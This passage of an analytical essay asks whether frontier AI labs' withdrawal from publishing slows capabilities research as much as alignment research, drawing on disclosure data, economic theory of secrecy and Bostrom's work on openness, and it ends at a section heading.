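# How much AI capabilities research depends on open science, and what secrecy costs it

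## The claim that secrecy hurts alignment research more, and the reply

For most of its history, artificial intelligence was an open science. Researchers in universities, and later in companies, published their methods, code and datasets, and built on one another's results within months. After about 2020, the companies that train the most capable models began to publish less, and several stopped describing how they build those models. Some writers on AI safety hold that this secrecy does the most harm to research on keeping AI systems under control. The reply is that the rest of AI research also grew out of open papers and shared code, so secrecy should have slowed it too, perhaps by about as much. This matters in deciding whether a lab should publish, because secrecy that hampers outside safety researchers may also delay the systems they worry about.

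### Terms

*Capabilities research* is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. *Alignment research* is work meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The two sometimes overlap. For example, researchers interested in alignment contributed much to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained towards the ones they prefer. This method also turned awkward text predictors into products that people would pay for. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

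A lab can release some parts of its work while keeping others secret. It can publish a paper explaining a method, the code that implements it, the data the model learned from, or the weights, which are the billions of numbers that are set during training and make up the finished model. *Open weights* means only that anyone may download those numbers. An outsider can then run the model, alter it and examine its internals, but cannot tell from the weights how the lab produced them.

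The layers matter here because a rival lab with its own models mostly wants the recipe, while an outsider studying how a model reaches its answers mostly wants the weights. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and safety, gives the example of Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into parts people may be able to interpret). Outsiders can use Gemma Scope fully only because Google also released the weights of the underlying Gemma models. A lab could therefore keep its recipe secret and still support a good part of alignment research by releasing its weights.

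The *cost of secrecy* is the proportion by which secrecy lowers a field's rate of progress, compared with the same field publishing openly. If R_open is the rate when everyone publishes and R_secret the rate when the labs withhold, the cost is

c = 1 − R_secret / R_open

Nobody can observe R_open for today's labs, so every estimate of c involves a guess about how their research would have gone in the open. The *asymmetry claim* is that c is larger for alignment research than for capabilities research. The reply is that c is roughly equal in the two fields. Secrecy could still do harm if that were true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an open world capabilities research would reach a dangerous level in 8 years and alignment research would be ready for it in 10. If c is 20 per cent in both fields, these times become 10 and 12.5 years, and the dangerous interval grows from 2 years to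 2.5.

### The asymmetry claim

The strongest version of the claim compares what each field can use in place of shared knowledge. A frontier lab has the money and compute to redo experiments that a rival has kept secret. It can learn what works from how customers use its products. It is also large enough to have a scientific community of its own. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* recommends the same arrangement for alignment, a central organisation "open on the inside, closed to the outside", and criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that might have become one, for not doing so.

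Progress in capabilities is also easier to measure. A researcher who changes a training method can check fairly quickly whether the model now predicts text better, but there is no comparable number for judging a theory of how models might deceive their overseers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities for this reason. Where measurement is poor, researchers have to rely more on criticism from other people, and secrecy keeps those people from seeing the work.

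Outside the labs, alignment researchers are few and often work alone. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous researcher porby, describes their position through imagined cases. In one, an independent researcher finds a training trick that helps with safety but would also make models far more capable, and has no trusted colleague to tell. In another, an employee of a large technology company finds a result useful for alignment. The company will not pursue it because it does not improve capabilities, and will not release it because it might reveal future products. Porby proposed a private repository with graded access. About a dozen people in the field heard the proposal, and none was enthusiastic, as it did not seem to solve a problem that any of them had. Their response is weak evidence against the claim that secrecy hurts alignment research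 more, though the people porby could reach may have been better connected than the isolated researchers the repository was meant for.

The same discussion also asked whether private research had already made independent safety research ineffective. Outsiders could be studying models that the labs have long since surpassed, so their findings may not carry over, or they could spend a year on something a lab has already finished but not published. Outdated models are a bigger problem for some work than for other work. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can still get results from small or old models. But even a modest design change can keep those results from carrying over. The readability of a model's neurons changed markedly when Anthropic tried a different activation function, the softmax linear unit.

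The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the general complaint. Outsiders know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and they know least about the models that companies use only internally. This makes independent study harder. The report acknowledges that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is also concerned about internal systems in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He proposes a compromise in which the public would know what the latest systems can do, and scientists could do alignment research on them and criticise the company's case for their safety, while the weights would be kept from terrorists. He says he is not confident in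 it. Some researchers share his expectation that labs will keep such systems to themselves. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. Twenty opinions about the future are weak evidence, and they concern access to models more than publication of methods.

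Other writers base policy proposals on the asymmetry. The position paper *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring each lab to distil its frontier model (train a much smaller model to imitate it) and release the result so that outsiders can test safety methods on it. It estimates the cost at under $100,000, about 0.1 per cent of the large model's training budget, so safety research would gain a lot for little spending by the lab. Yet the paper also lists faster AI progress in general among the benefits, and cites open software libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow as precedents. If openness speeds up capabilities research too, secrecy presumably slows it, and the asymmetry claim needs an argument that secrecy slows alignment research more.

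### The advice to keep ideas private

Some alignment researchers draw the opposite conclusion and advise their colleagues to publish less. MIRI made nondisclosure its default in 2018. These researchers argue that capabilities research has far more people and money than alignment, so more people there will use an idea that helps both fields. They also argue that few ideas help only alignment, since someone who understands a model better can usually improve it. And if alignment is the harder problem, with more steps that researchers must take one after another, then speeding up capabilities research is especially harmful because it leaves less time for those steps.

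The usual objection to keeping alignment research secret is that capabilities researchers already have more ideas than they can test and ignore most that arrive without experiments. Another objection rests on the relative size of the two fields. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher, all equally able. If every alignment researcher switched to capabilities, the capabilities workforce would grow by a tenth, and the accidental help from alignment papers should be worth less than that. Secrecy would then do more harm than good if it halved the speed of alignment research. A defender of secrecy can answer that this argument relies on averages and leaves out the few pioneers who search obscure literature for the one piece they lack. A comment under the post *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous* accepts that publishing speeds up capabilities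 but still favors it. Its writer prefers a world where capabilities are six months ahead but everyone has good tools for looking inside models to a world with neither the head start nor the tools. The six-month figure is an assumption, with no measurement behind it.

Advising alignment researchers to keep their work private makes sense only if capabilities researchers gain from what other people publish. If they gain from the papers of a small field that isn't trying to help them, they presumably gained more from one another's papers when those still appeared. That makes it awkward to claim both that open publication helps capabilities research and that the labs' own secrecy hardly hurts it. The two claims don't quite contradict each other, because the labs can still read everything that universities and smaller companies publish, and lose only what their rivals hide.

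### The reply in four premises

The reply requires four things to be true, and any of them could fail while the others stand.

1. Capabilities research drew heavily on open science.
2. The frontier labs have withdrawn from open science.
3. Their withdrawal slowed capabilities research.
4. The slowdown is about as large, in proportion, as the one in alignment research.

The case that AI capabilities research depends on open science is mainly historical. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), an essay by four directors of the university's institute for human-centred AI, cites back-propagation (the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, which its developers shared openly in the 1980s), Geoffrey Hinton's work at Toronto on speech and images, public datasets such as ImageNet, and free software such as PyTorch. These examples show that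 open results went into modern AI, but not how much they contributed compared with compute, or whether a company would soon have found them on its own. Evidence on those points comes from tracing published ideas into current models and from statistical attempts to divide measured progress between compute and methods. Even if AI research relied heavily on open science in the past, it would remain uncertain whether the labs still need it.

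To judge how far the labs have withdrawn from open publication, we can look at how many papers they publish, how long they hold them back, and what their technical reports leave out. These should be considered separately, because a lab that delays a paper by six months, as the Stanford directors say Google DeepMind now does, has withdrawn less than a lab that never writes one.

It is much harder to establish whether the withdrawal slowed anything, and people in the field have asserted that it did more often than they have measured it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, François Chollet, who devised the ARC test of abstract puzzles, said that OpenAI had probably set progress towards AGI back by 5 to 10 years. He blamed the delay on OpenAI ending open publication at the frontier and drawing everyone into work on large language models, without saying how much each contributed. Mike Knoop,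 his partner in a prize for solving ARC, argued that closed research made the new ideas the test required less likely. Closed labs have since done well on the test. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model scored 97.5 per cent on the original version. Knoop could still be right, because an open field might have reached that score sooner. Trend data, the time rivals take to reproduce a withheld result, and experiments on secrecy in other sciences offer indirect evidence of how fast an open field would have moved.

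It is also hard to say who loses from secrecy. The *private loss* is what a lab loses by withholding its own results, and the *field-wide loss* is what all labs lose when all withhold. Imagine five labs that each discover a different technique every year, and each technique cuts the compute needed for a given capability by 10 per cent. If all five labs publish, each can use that year's five techniques and save 41 per cent of the compute. If one lab withholds while the others publish, it still saves 41 per cent, while its rivals save 34 per cent. If all withhold and nothing leaks, each saves 10 per cent. In this example, the private loss is zero and the field-wide loss is very large. In practice, ideas leak and labs rediscover one another's techniques, which reduces the field-wide loss, perhaps by a lot.

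Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist and the industry's best-known advocate of openness, has argued that secrecy has both costs. Verdict quoted him in November 2023 as saying, "If you do [AI research] in secret, you fall behind", which is a claim about private cost. In Futurum Group's *The View from Davos with Meta's Yann LeCun* (2025), he made a claim about field-wide cost, saying that AI had advanced so fast because information circulates freely and that progress would inevitably slow if companies stopped sharing it. He added that the best scientists avoid a lab where they may not talk about their work, and that outsiders improve what Meta releases. The five-lab example includes neither of these private costs. LeCun has since left Meta, and in a speech transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he said that a worldwide open effort could surpass the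 proprietary systems. He knows the field from the inside, but he was defending his employer's strategy in the earlier remarks and his own project in the speech.

The five-lab example also holds each lab's effort fixed, but openness may change how much effort labs make. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that each choose what share of their compute to devote to capabilities research, which adds to a hazard that falls on everyone. If every lab published its findings immediately, all would work from one shared frontier, and each would bear the full hazard that its own research adds. In the model, the labs then slow to the pace they would have chosen under a common rule. Publication could thus make each experiment more useful to the field but lead labs to run fewer of them, in which case secrecy might speed up capabilities research. The paper notes that real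 releases fall short of this ideal because they come late and labs keep some research private. Still, estimating how secrecy affects capabilities research requires stating whether labs would devote as much effort to it in an open world as they do now.

The claim of equal proportions is the most open to challenge of the four. Supporting it requires a figure for each field on a common scale, and alignment research has no agreed measure of progress. The available evidence is indirect: how long outsiders take to reproduce results in each field, how often they need access that only a lab can grant, and how many of each field's researchers work inside the labs, where they can read at least their own employer's secrets.

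## How far AI companies have withdrawn from publishing

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2020 and in 2023

When OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, it published much of what a rival would need to attempt a copy. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the model's size as 175 billion parameters, or weights, in 96 layers. It gives the same measurements for seven smaller models, with the learning rate and batch size used for each. The design followed the earlier GPT-2 except for one change to the attention layers, which the paper describes. The paper also lists the sources of the training data. About 60 per cent of the mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI had filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

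A reader of the GPT-3 paper could work out how much compute the training run took. Training needs roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. But Brown and colleagues described two of the datasets only as "internet-based books corpora", and OpenAI did not release the weights.

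When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nobody outside the company could do the same calculation for it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens, and it omits most of the other details that the GPT-3 paper included.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | GPT-2 design with alternating dense and sparse attention | "Transformer-style", no further detail |
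| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Training data | Five sources, with the weight of each | Public data and licensed data, no further detail |
| Tokens read | 300 billion | Withheld |
| Training compute | Listed in an appendix | Withheld |
| Hardware | V100 chips on a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training settings | Batch size and learning rate for eight model sizes | Withheld |

The GPT-4 report leaves out the information needed to build the model, but it is long, and most of it covers what the model can do and how it can go wrong. It also explains how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Rivals learned that such forecasts can work, but not which training methods made the models so predictable or how much compute any of them used, since the graph shows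 compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI also released its code for testing models.

The report gives competition and safety as the reasons for the omissions. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main one. He also made the safety argument. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy* quotes him as saying "Flat out, we were wrong" about the company's earlier openness, because AGI would one day be too powerful to give away. Both reasons assume that the missing details would have helped others build comparable models. OpenAI was in a good position to judge that, but a company that fears its competitors may also withhold details that would have been of little use to them.

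### Conference papers

OpenAI might have been unusual, but *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covers the wider field. The study used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell markedly. Coakley and colleagues take this to mean that companies now publish fewer papers. But the total number of papers grew from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, so companies could have published more every year and still accounted for a smaller share.

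Meanwhile the field became much more open. Among papers that report experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 per cent to 64 per cent, and the share with neither fell from 29 per cent to 4 per cent. Papers counted as having open code if they linked to it, even if the link was broken or the code was incomplete, so other researchers can probably reuse less than these figures suggest. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that independent teams could reproduce 64 per cent of the 2024 papers, up from 28 per cent in 2014. This estimate is much weaker because it relies on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, and five of the fifteen that shared only data.

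Since 2018, papers with an industry author have tended to document their experiments more fully than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the industry papers still reaching conferences may be essentially academic research, or may share code that no longer gives the company an edge. If they are right, a company that holds back its valuable work publishes fewer papers, and those papers look more open than before even if the company has not become more forthcoming.

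*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) finds a similar peak in corporate funding. The study identified funders from the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies funded 4 per cent of the papers from 2016, 11 per cent of those from 2020 and 9 per cent of those from 2022. The true shares are probably higher, since a company's own employees may not acknowledge its funding. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database did not cover it. The data also stop in 2022, before GPT-4, and a fall of two percentage points in two years could be the start of a decline or just noise.

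The same study found that 12 per cent of company-funded papers between 2018 and 2022 were highly cited, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. A small drop in company papers could therefore be a greater loss to other researchers than the number of papers suggests. However, citations are an imperfect measure of usefulness, and well-known companies attract attention whatever they publish.

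Both studies cover only conferences, and companies have been moving their announcements elsewhere. The GPT-3 paper appeared at NeurIPS, while OpenAI released the GPT-4 report on its own. *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* (Grasso, 2026), an Italian news article, reports that people at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, speak of the "blogification" of research, meaning that companies announce models in blog posts and technical reports, and release code or data outside academic channels. In a count of conference papers, this looks like withdrawal even when the blog post explains everything. Such a count also can't show whether a company published its most important results.

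### Companies that publish nothing

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for criticizing unreliable medical research, posted a preprint that counts papers by company instead. It covers 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, from 1998 to 2025. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 had never led a research paper. In 2025 the 317 companies together led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, about one in a thousand.

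The researchers counted a paper only if its first or last author worked at the company, since those positions usually go to the people who did or directed most of the work. A company whose staff contributed to many university-led projects could score zero. Preprints also counted, and Grasso reports that they made up 688 of the 2,077 publications found, so slow peer review does not explain the zeros.

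Sixteen companies produced 60 per cent of the papers and drew 92 per cent of the citations, with OpenAI alone drawing 39 per cent. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. Universities also contributed to much of this work, as 38 per cent of the company authors held a post at a university or research institute at the same time.

These numbers are poor evidence that companies have withdrawn from publishing. Most of them are totals over the whole period, which can't show a decline, and they include companies that never published in the first place. Many of the 317 presumably sell products that use other companies' models and do little research themselves. The restriction to private companies also excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have published a great deal of AI research, so one paper in a thousand is not the whole industry's share.

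The preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, is more useful as evidence about incentives. The correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, which is close to zero. A start-up can raise money at a very high valuation without showing its research to other scientists. Grasso notes that the Chinese companies in the study published more steadily than the American ones, so national habits seem to matter too.

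### Disclosures about the models themselves

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on what they disclose about their flagship models, regardless of where they publish it. Its 100 indicators range from the sources of training data to usage policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

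Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. For companies that sent no report, such as Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers searched for the information themselves. A company could therefore lose points in 2025 without hiding anything it had disclosed before.

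Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, and these changes could easily explain losses that small. They less easily explain OpenAI's loss of 14 points and Meta's of 29. Mistral lost 37, probably in part because it didn't submit a report. The rankings are more robust than the scores, because all the companies faced the same indicators in any one year. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

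The most direct evidence of withdrawal is that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3's) but not in 2025, though it was still among the three highest scorers. The other two were IBM, which scored 95, and Writer. All three sell mainly to other businesses, and none trains frontier models. The large developers' scores cluster in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

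Training data and training compute are among the topics companies disclose least about, and OpenAI had withheld both in 2023. Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee openness about them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose flagship models are free to download, average 30 points, well below the overall mean. But the index also rewards disclosures about energy use, usage policies and other matters that would hardly help a rival train a better model, so a developer could gain many points while keeping its main training methods secret, or score badly despite having published its best ideas.

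### When the retreat began, and how far it went

AI companies seem to have begun withdrawing from publishing around 2020, some later than others. The corporate share of conference papers peaked around then, and OpenAI's clearest change came between the GPT-3 paper of May 2020 and the GPT-4 report of March 2023. Google DeepMind's six-month delay on some papers and Meta's policy changes came later. The transparency index cannot be used to date the start because its first edition appeared in October 2023.

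The open literature grew enormously over roughly the same period. Experimental papers made up about 90 per cent of papers at the five conferences in 2014 and 94 per cent in 2024. Applying Coakley and colleagues' percentages to these experimental papers gives about 120 with open code and open data in 2014 and about 7,200 in 2024. Some employees of the leading developers helped write these open papers.

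AI research as a whole has therefore become more open, but the leading developers have stopped explaining how they train their best models, which is probably what their rivals would most like to read. These labs have withdrawn only partly from open science, because they still publish other research.

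## What economic theory predicts about the cost of secrecy

Economic theory gives several reasons to expect the frontier labs' secrecy to slow capabilities research. In theory, secrecy could also speed it up, because a company may invest more in research when it can keep the results to itself.

### Repeated work and missed combinations

Any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. After one lab has paid to discover a better training method, a second lab could adopt it for very little, but if the first lab keeps the method secret, the second must pay to discover it again or do without it. Paul David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, argues that disclosure makes knowledge grow faster because other researchers can check a finding sooner, fewer of them repeat work already done, and the finding reaches people with skills or equipment that its discoverer lacks.

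A lab that repeats a rival's failure doesn't even get the working method it would get from repeating a success, and the rival has a reason not to warn it. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that both start on a risky project, which may be impossible, and can switch to a safe project worth much less. A firm that finds the risky project is a dead end switches to the safe one without telling its competitor, which keeps working on the risky one. A firm that has heard nothing for a long time cannot tell whether its competitor is still trying or has given up, so the weaker firm eventually abandons the risky project even though it might have worked.

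Akcigit and Liu ran the model with figures based on the drug industry and a one-in-six chance that the risky drug is possible. The firms spend a combined 14.9 years of research on risky drugs for each success when they hide their dead ends, compared with 11 years when they share them. Secrecy therefore reduces the number of successes per year of risky research by 26 per cent. The firms' combined expected profit falls by less, about 12 or 13 per cent. Most of that loss comes from work on known dead ends, and very little from giving up too early. The loss stays at about 12 per cent even when the safe project earns only a dollar more than it costs, because any advantage is enough to make a firm hide its failure.

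AI research also involves much trial and error, and a failed training run can be expensive. But conference papers rarely describe failures, so if a lab published only its successes, other labs would still repeat many of its failed experiments. The drug example also has only two firms and a single winner for each project, whereas several AI labs can sell similar models at once.

Secrecy also prevents firms from combining ideas that would be useful together. Dasaratha (2019), in *Innovation and Strategic Network Formation*, models many firms that create technologies by combining several ideas, some their own and some learned from other firms. Each firm chooses how open to be. Openness helps it learn from others, but secrecy protects what it already has. The firms settle at a level of contact on the border between a sparse network and a dense one, where a little more contact would spread ideas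 much further. More contact would make innovation much faster and raise average profits, but no firm opens up further on its own because much of the benefit would go to other firms. The result is theoretical and does not show how close any real industry is to that border.

### Uncorrected errors

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor and former chairman of the Avco-Everett Research Laboratory, argued that secrecy also protects mistakes. His essay *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) is about military technology in peacetime, and its title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz follows Karl Popper in describing science as trial and the elimination of error, and he thinks secrecy damages both. Someone with a really new idea usually has to win support outside an organisation before its leaders will listen, which is much harder in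 a secret project.

Kantrowitz distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to preserve to protect their prestige, politics or money. Critics can attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings when the science is open, but in a secret project the disagreement tends to become a political fight that the more powerful side wins.

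Secrecy should therefore do little harm to a project that aims at a small, predictable improvement, and a lot of harm to one that aims at a large advance that needs invention. Kantrowitz also expected the harm to grow over time, as people gradually learn to use secrecy to hide failures and advance their careers, and the habit spreads. A new organisation formed in an emergency can escape this for a while because its staff still have the habits they brought with them. He used this to explain why secret research worked well in the Second World War. If he is right, secrecy would have done little harm at first to frontier labs that hired researchers from an open field, and would be doing more now.

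Kantrowitz's most interesting evidence concerns cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians with no access to the agency's secrets. Inman feared that their work would show other countries that their codes were insecure, or lead to codes that the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz replied that the objection made sense only if a small open programme could find things that other countries' secret programmes would miss. In that case, he asked, why shouldn't the NSA be missing things too? He also pointed out that technology had advanced fastest in the most open societies, but those societies differed from others in many ways besides openness. He admitted that researchers like himself have a strong bias towards openness because they get ahead by publishing.

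Critics object that Kantrowitz's essay gives few examples and that there are good counterexamples. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by comparing how they encrypt slightly different messages, years before academic researchers did. Kantrowitz allowed that secrecy can succeed in the short term during wartime, which covers the Manhattan Project, but the NSA had been secret for decades. Private companies also develop most of their products in secret without obviously failing in the way he describes.

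Critics mainly doubt that the damage from secrecy keeps growing. As far as outsiders can tell, secret agencies and defence contractors did not become dramatically worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. If the harm stays steady, an organisation might reasonably accept it in return for a lead over its rivals. However, the record is hard to interpret, because budgets also changed and nobody knows how well the same organisations would have done in the open. Defence research was also not completely closed. *Balancing National Security Concerns with Scientific Openness*, an article from the American Physical Society, calls American defence technology the best in the world and partly credits open criticism of its failures.

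Unlike many secret military projects, AI companies have customers and public benchmarks that soon reveal when a model is worse than its competitors, even if nobody outside knows why. This should limit how long a lab can hold on to a mistaken idea about capabilities, but it does much less to expose a mistaken belief that a model is safe.

### Incentives to invest

A company that has to share a discovery at once may decide not to pay for the research. *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David, 1985) describes how scientists and companies handle this problem differently. Scientists earn recognition by being the first to disclose a finding, which rewards both effort and openness, but governments or donors have to pay for the research. Companies look for private returns, which usually require some control over who can use their discoveries.

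Frontier labs need large sums from investors and customers. If every improvement were shared immediately, each lab would earn less from finding one and might spend less on research. When one lab has a secret lead, the others can also end up spending more to catch up. Much of their extra work would repeat what the leader had already done, but some would probably produce something new. Theory alone can't show whether this extra research would make up for the progress the field loses to secrecy.

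### Bostrom's analysis of openness in AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed these effects for AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), written when the leading companies still regularly presented their latest work at conferences. By openness he mainly means releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. His conclusions depend on the time frame and on who becomes more open.

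In the short run, before anyone has time to do much new research, openness can only spread existing techniques, so that more people can use them and applications arrive sooner. Bostrom expected this effect to be positive but small, because so much was already public. Greater openness would presumably have a larger effect today, because the labs hold back more.

Over a longer period, incentives begin to matter, and Bostrom distinguishes a general rule from one lab's decision. A law or strong social norm that pushed all developers towards openness would reduce duplication and help information move between organisations. But it would also make new ideas less profitable, so companies might invest less. Several incentives would remain. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a temporary lead. A company can also profit from something it owns that the new idea makes more valuable, as when a software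 firm gives away a program and sells technical support for it. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and doing original research helps a firm understand other people's work. Bostrom concludes that the overall effect of such a rule on the speed of progress is ambiguous.

A single lab that becomes more open for altruistic reasons does not weaken its rivals' incentives in the same way. Bostrom's best guess is that this would speed up progress, especially if the lab shares theory or better research processes instead of a product that competes with commercial ones. But he also cites a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some conditions, free innovation displaces so much commercial innovation that growth slows.

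The cost of secrecy concerns a whole field, so it is closer to Bostrom's case of a general rule of openness than to his case of a single lab choosing to share its work. He found the effect of a general rule ambiguous, so the cost could in principle be negative, meaning that secrecy would benefit the field.

Bostrom also considers the long run, when developers approach AI far more capable than people. He doubts that slightly more openness would change the speed of progress more than modestly, and he worries more about competition. If all the leading developers know the same methods, none has much of a lead. Suppose making a system safe takes six months after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a lead of a few weeks can't do that work, or adopt a safety measure that makes its system much slower, without letting a less careful rival overtake it. This is an argument for keeping some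 methods secret even if doing so slows research.

Bostrom also considers whether secrecy harms safety research more than capabilities research, and finds arguments on both sides. Secrecy keeps outside experts from making a system either safer or more effective, so "it may look like a tie". But he suggests that outsiders may matter more for safety, because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, since everyone benefits from it and the developer has stronger private reasons to work on performance.

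Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom gives a reason to expect the reverse, that secrecy would hurt capabilities research more than safety research. Safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so they would gain less than other AI researchers from a general move towards openness. This argument depends on safety researchers actually sharing their work, and MIRI made nondisclosure its default only a year later. Bostrom does not estimate the size of any of these effects and calls his conclusions tentative.

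### A model of shared and secret ideas

A note in Bostrom's paper contains a small model in which researchers find key ideas at random. He uses it to show that complete secrecy favours large groups, since each group has to find everything it needs by itself. The same formula can show how much a field might lose from secrecy. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose that 100 useful ideas are within reach in a given year, and that each of N groups has a probability p of finding any one of them. A group that learns nothing from the others has 100p ideas at the end of the year. An open field misses an idea only if every group misses it, which has a probability of (1 − p)^N. Everyone in the open field therefore has 100(1 − (1 − p)^N) ideas. If progress is proportional to the number of ideas a group can use, the cost of secrecy is

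c = 1 − p / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With five labs and p = 0.3, each lab has 30 ideas if they all keep their work secret and 83 if they all share it. The table also shows how many ideas each lab has if leaks give it half of the ones it missed but other labs found.

| | Ideas per group, secret | Ideas per group, open | Loss | Ideas per group, half leaked | Loss, half leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs, p = 0.3 | 30 | 83 | 64% | 57 | 32% |
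| Five labs, p = 0.6 | 60 | 99 | 39% | 79 | 20% |
| Ten small groups, p = 0.1 | 10 | 65 | 85% | 38 | 42% |

Leaks could reduce the losses by more than this, because an idea that four labs have found is harder to contain than one that a single lab has found. If each discovery by another group has a separate 50 per cent chance of leaking, the losses fall to 24, 9 and 34 per cent. Even a finished product can reveal that something can be done, and David notes that knowing this is an important step towards finding out how.

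The loss in this model depends on how many of the ideas a group can find alone and how many reach it from other groups. The formula is the same for capabilities and alignment. Secrecy would hurt alignment research more if alignment researchers resemble the ten small groups and the frontier labs resemble the five labs with p = 0.6, but showing this would require evidence about the size and isolation of the groups. A small start-up working on capabilities would have the same problem as a small alignment group, and a large alignment team inside a lab might have much less of one.

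The model treats all ideas as equally valuable. If the best ideas are also the easiest to find, every lab will find most of them and secrecy will slow research less. If most progress comes from a few ideas that are hard to find, a lab that misses one could fall far behind.

The model also leaves out how ideas build on one another. Suppose an advance needs three ideas, and each of five labs has probability p of finding any one of them. With p = 0.3, a secretive lab has about a 3 per cent chance of having all three, compared with 58 per cent in an open field. With p = 0.6, the figures are 22 and 97 per cent. Secrecy therefore does more harm when progress depends on combining ideas, and the proportional loss is greatest for labs that find few ideas alone.

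The model fixes the number of experiments, so it leaves out both the extra investment that secrecy may encourage and some of the waste that secrecy causes. Five secretive labs with p = 0.3 make 150 discoveries between them, but only 83 are distinct and the other 67 are repeats. If the field were open, the labs could spend part of the effort that went into repeats on something else.

Finally, the model leaves out computing power, which a lab can buy without learning anything from its rivals. If better methods and more computing power each accounted for half of the progress in capabilities, and their effects added together, a 64 per cent loss of ideas would slow overall progress by 32 per cent.

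## Tracing the published ideas and shared code inside frontier models

If capabilities research drew heavily on open science, the parts of a current model should trace back to papers and code that anyone could read. This is fairly easy to check for the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes long technical reports and cites the sources of its methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a language model trained on 33 trillion tokens, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Counting only the active parameters, the rule used to calculate GPT-3's training compute gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for V4, some 30 times GPT-3's total. DeepSeek judges that V4 trails the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months, so it is close enough to the frontier to be informative.

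### Thirteen parts of one model

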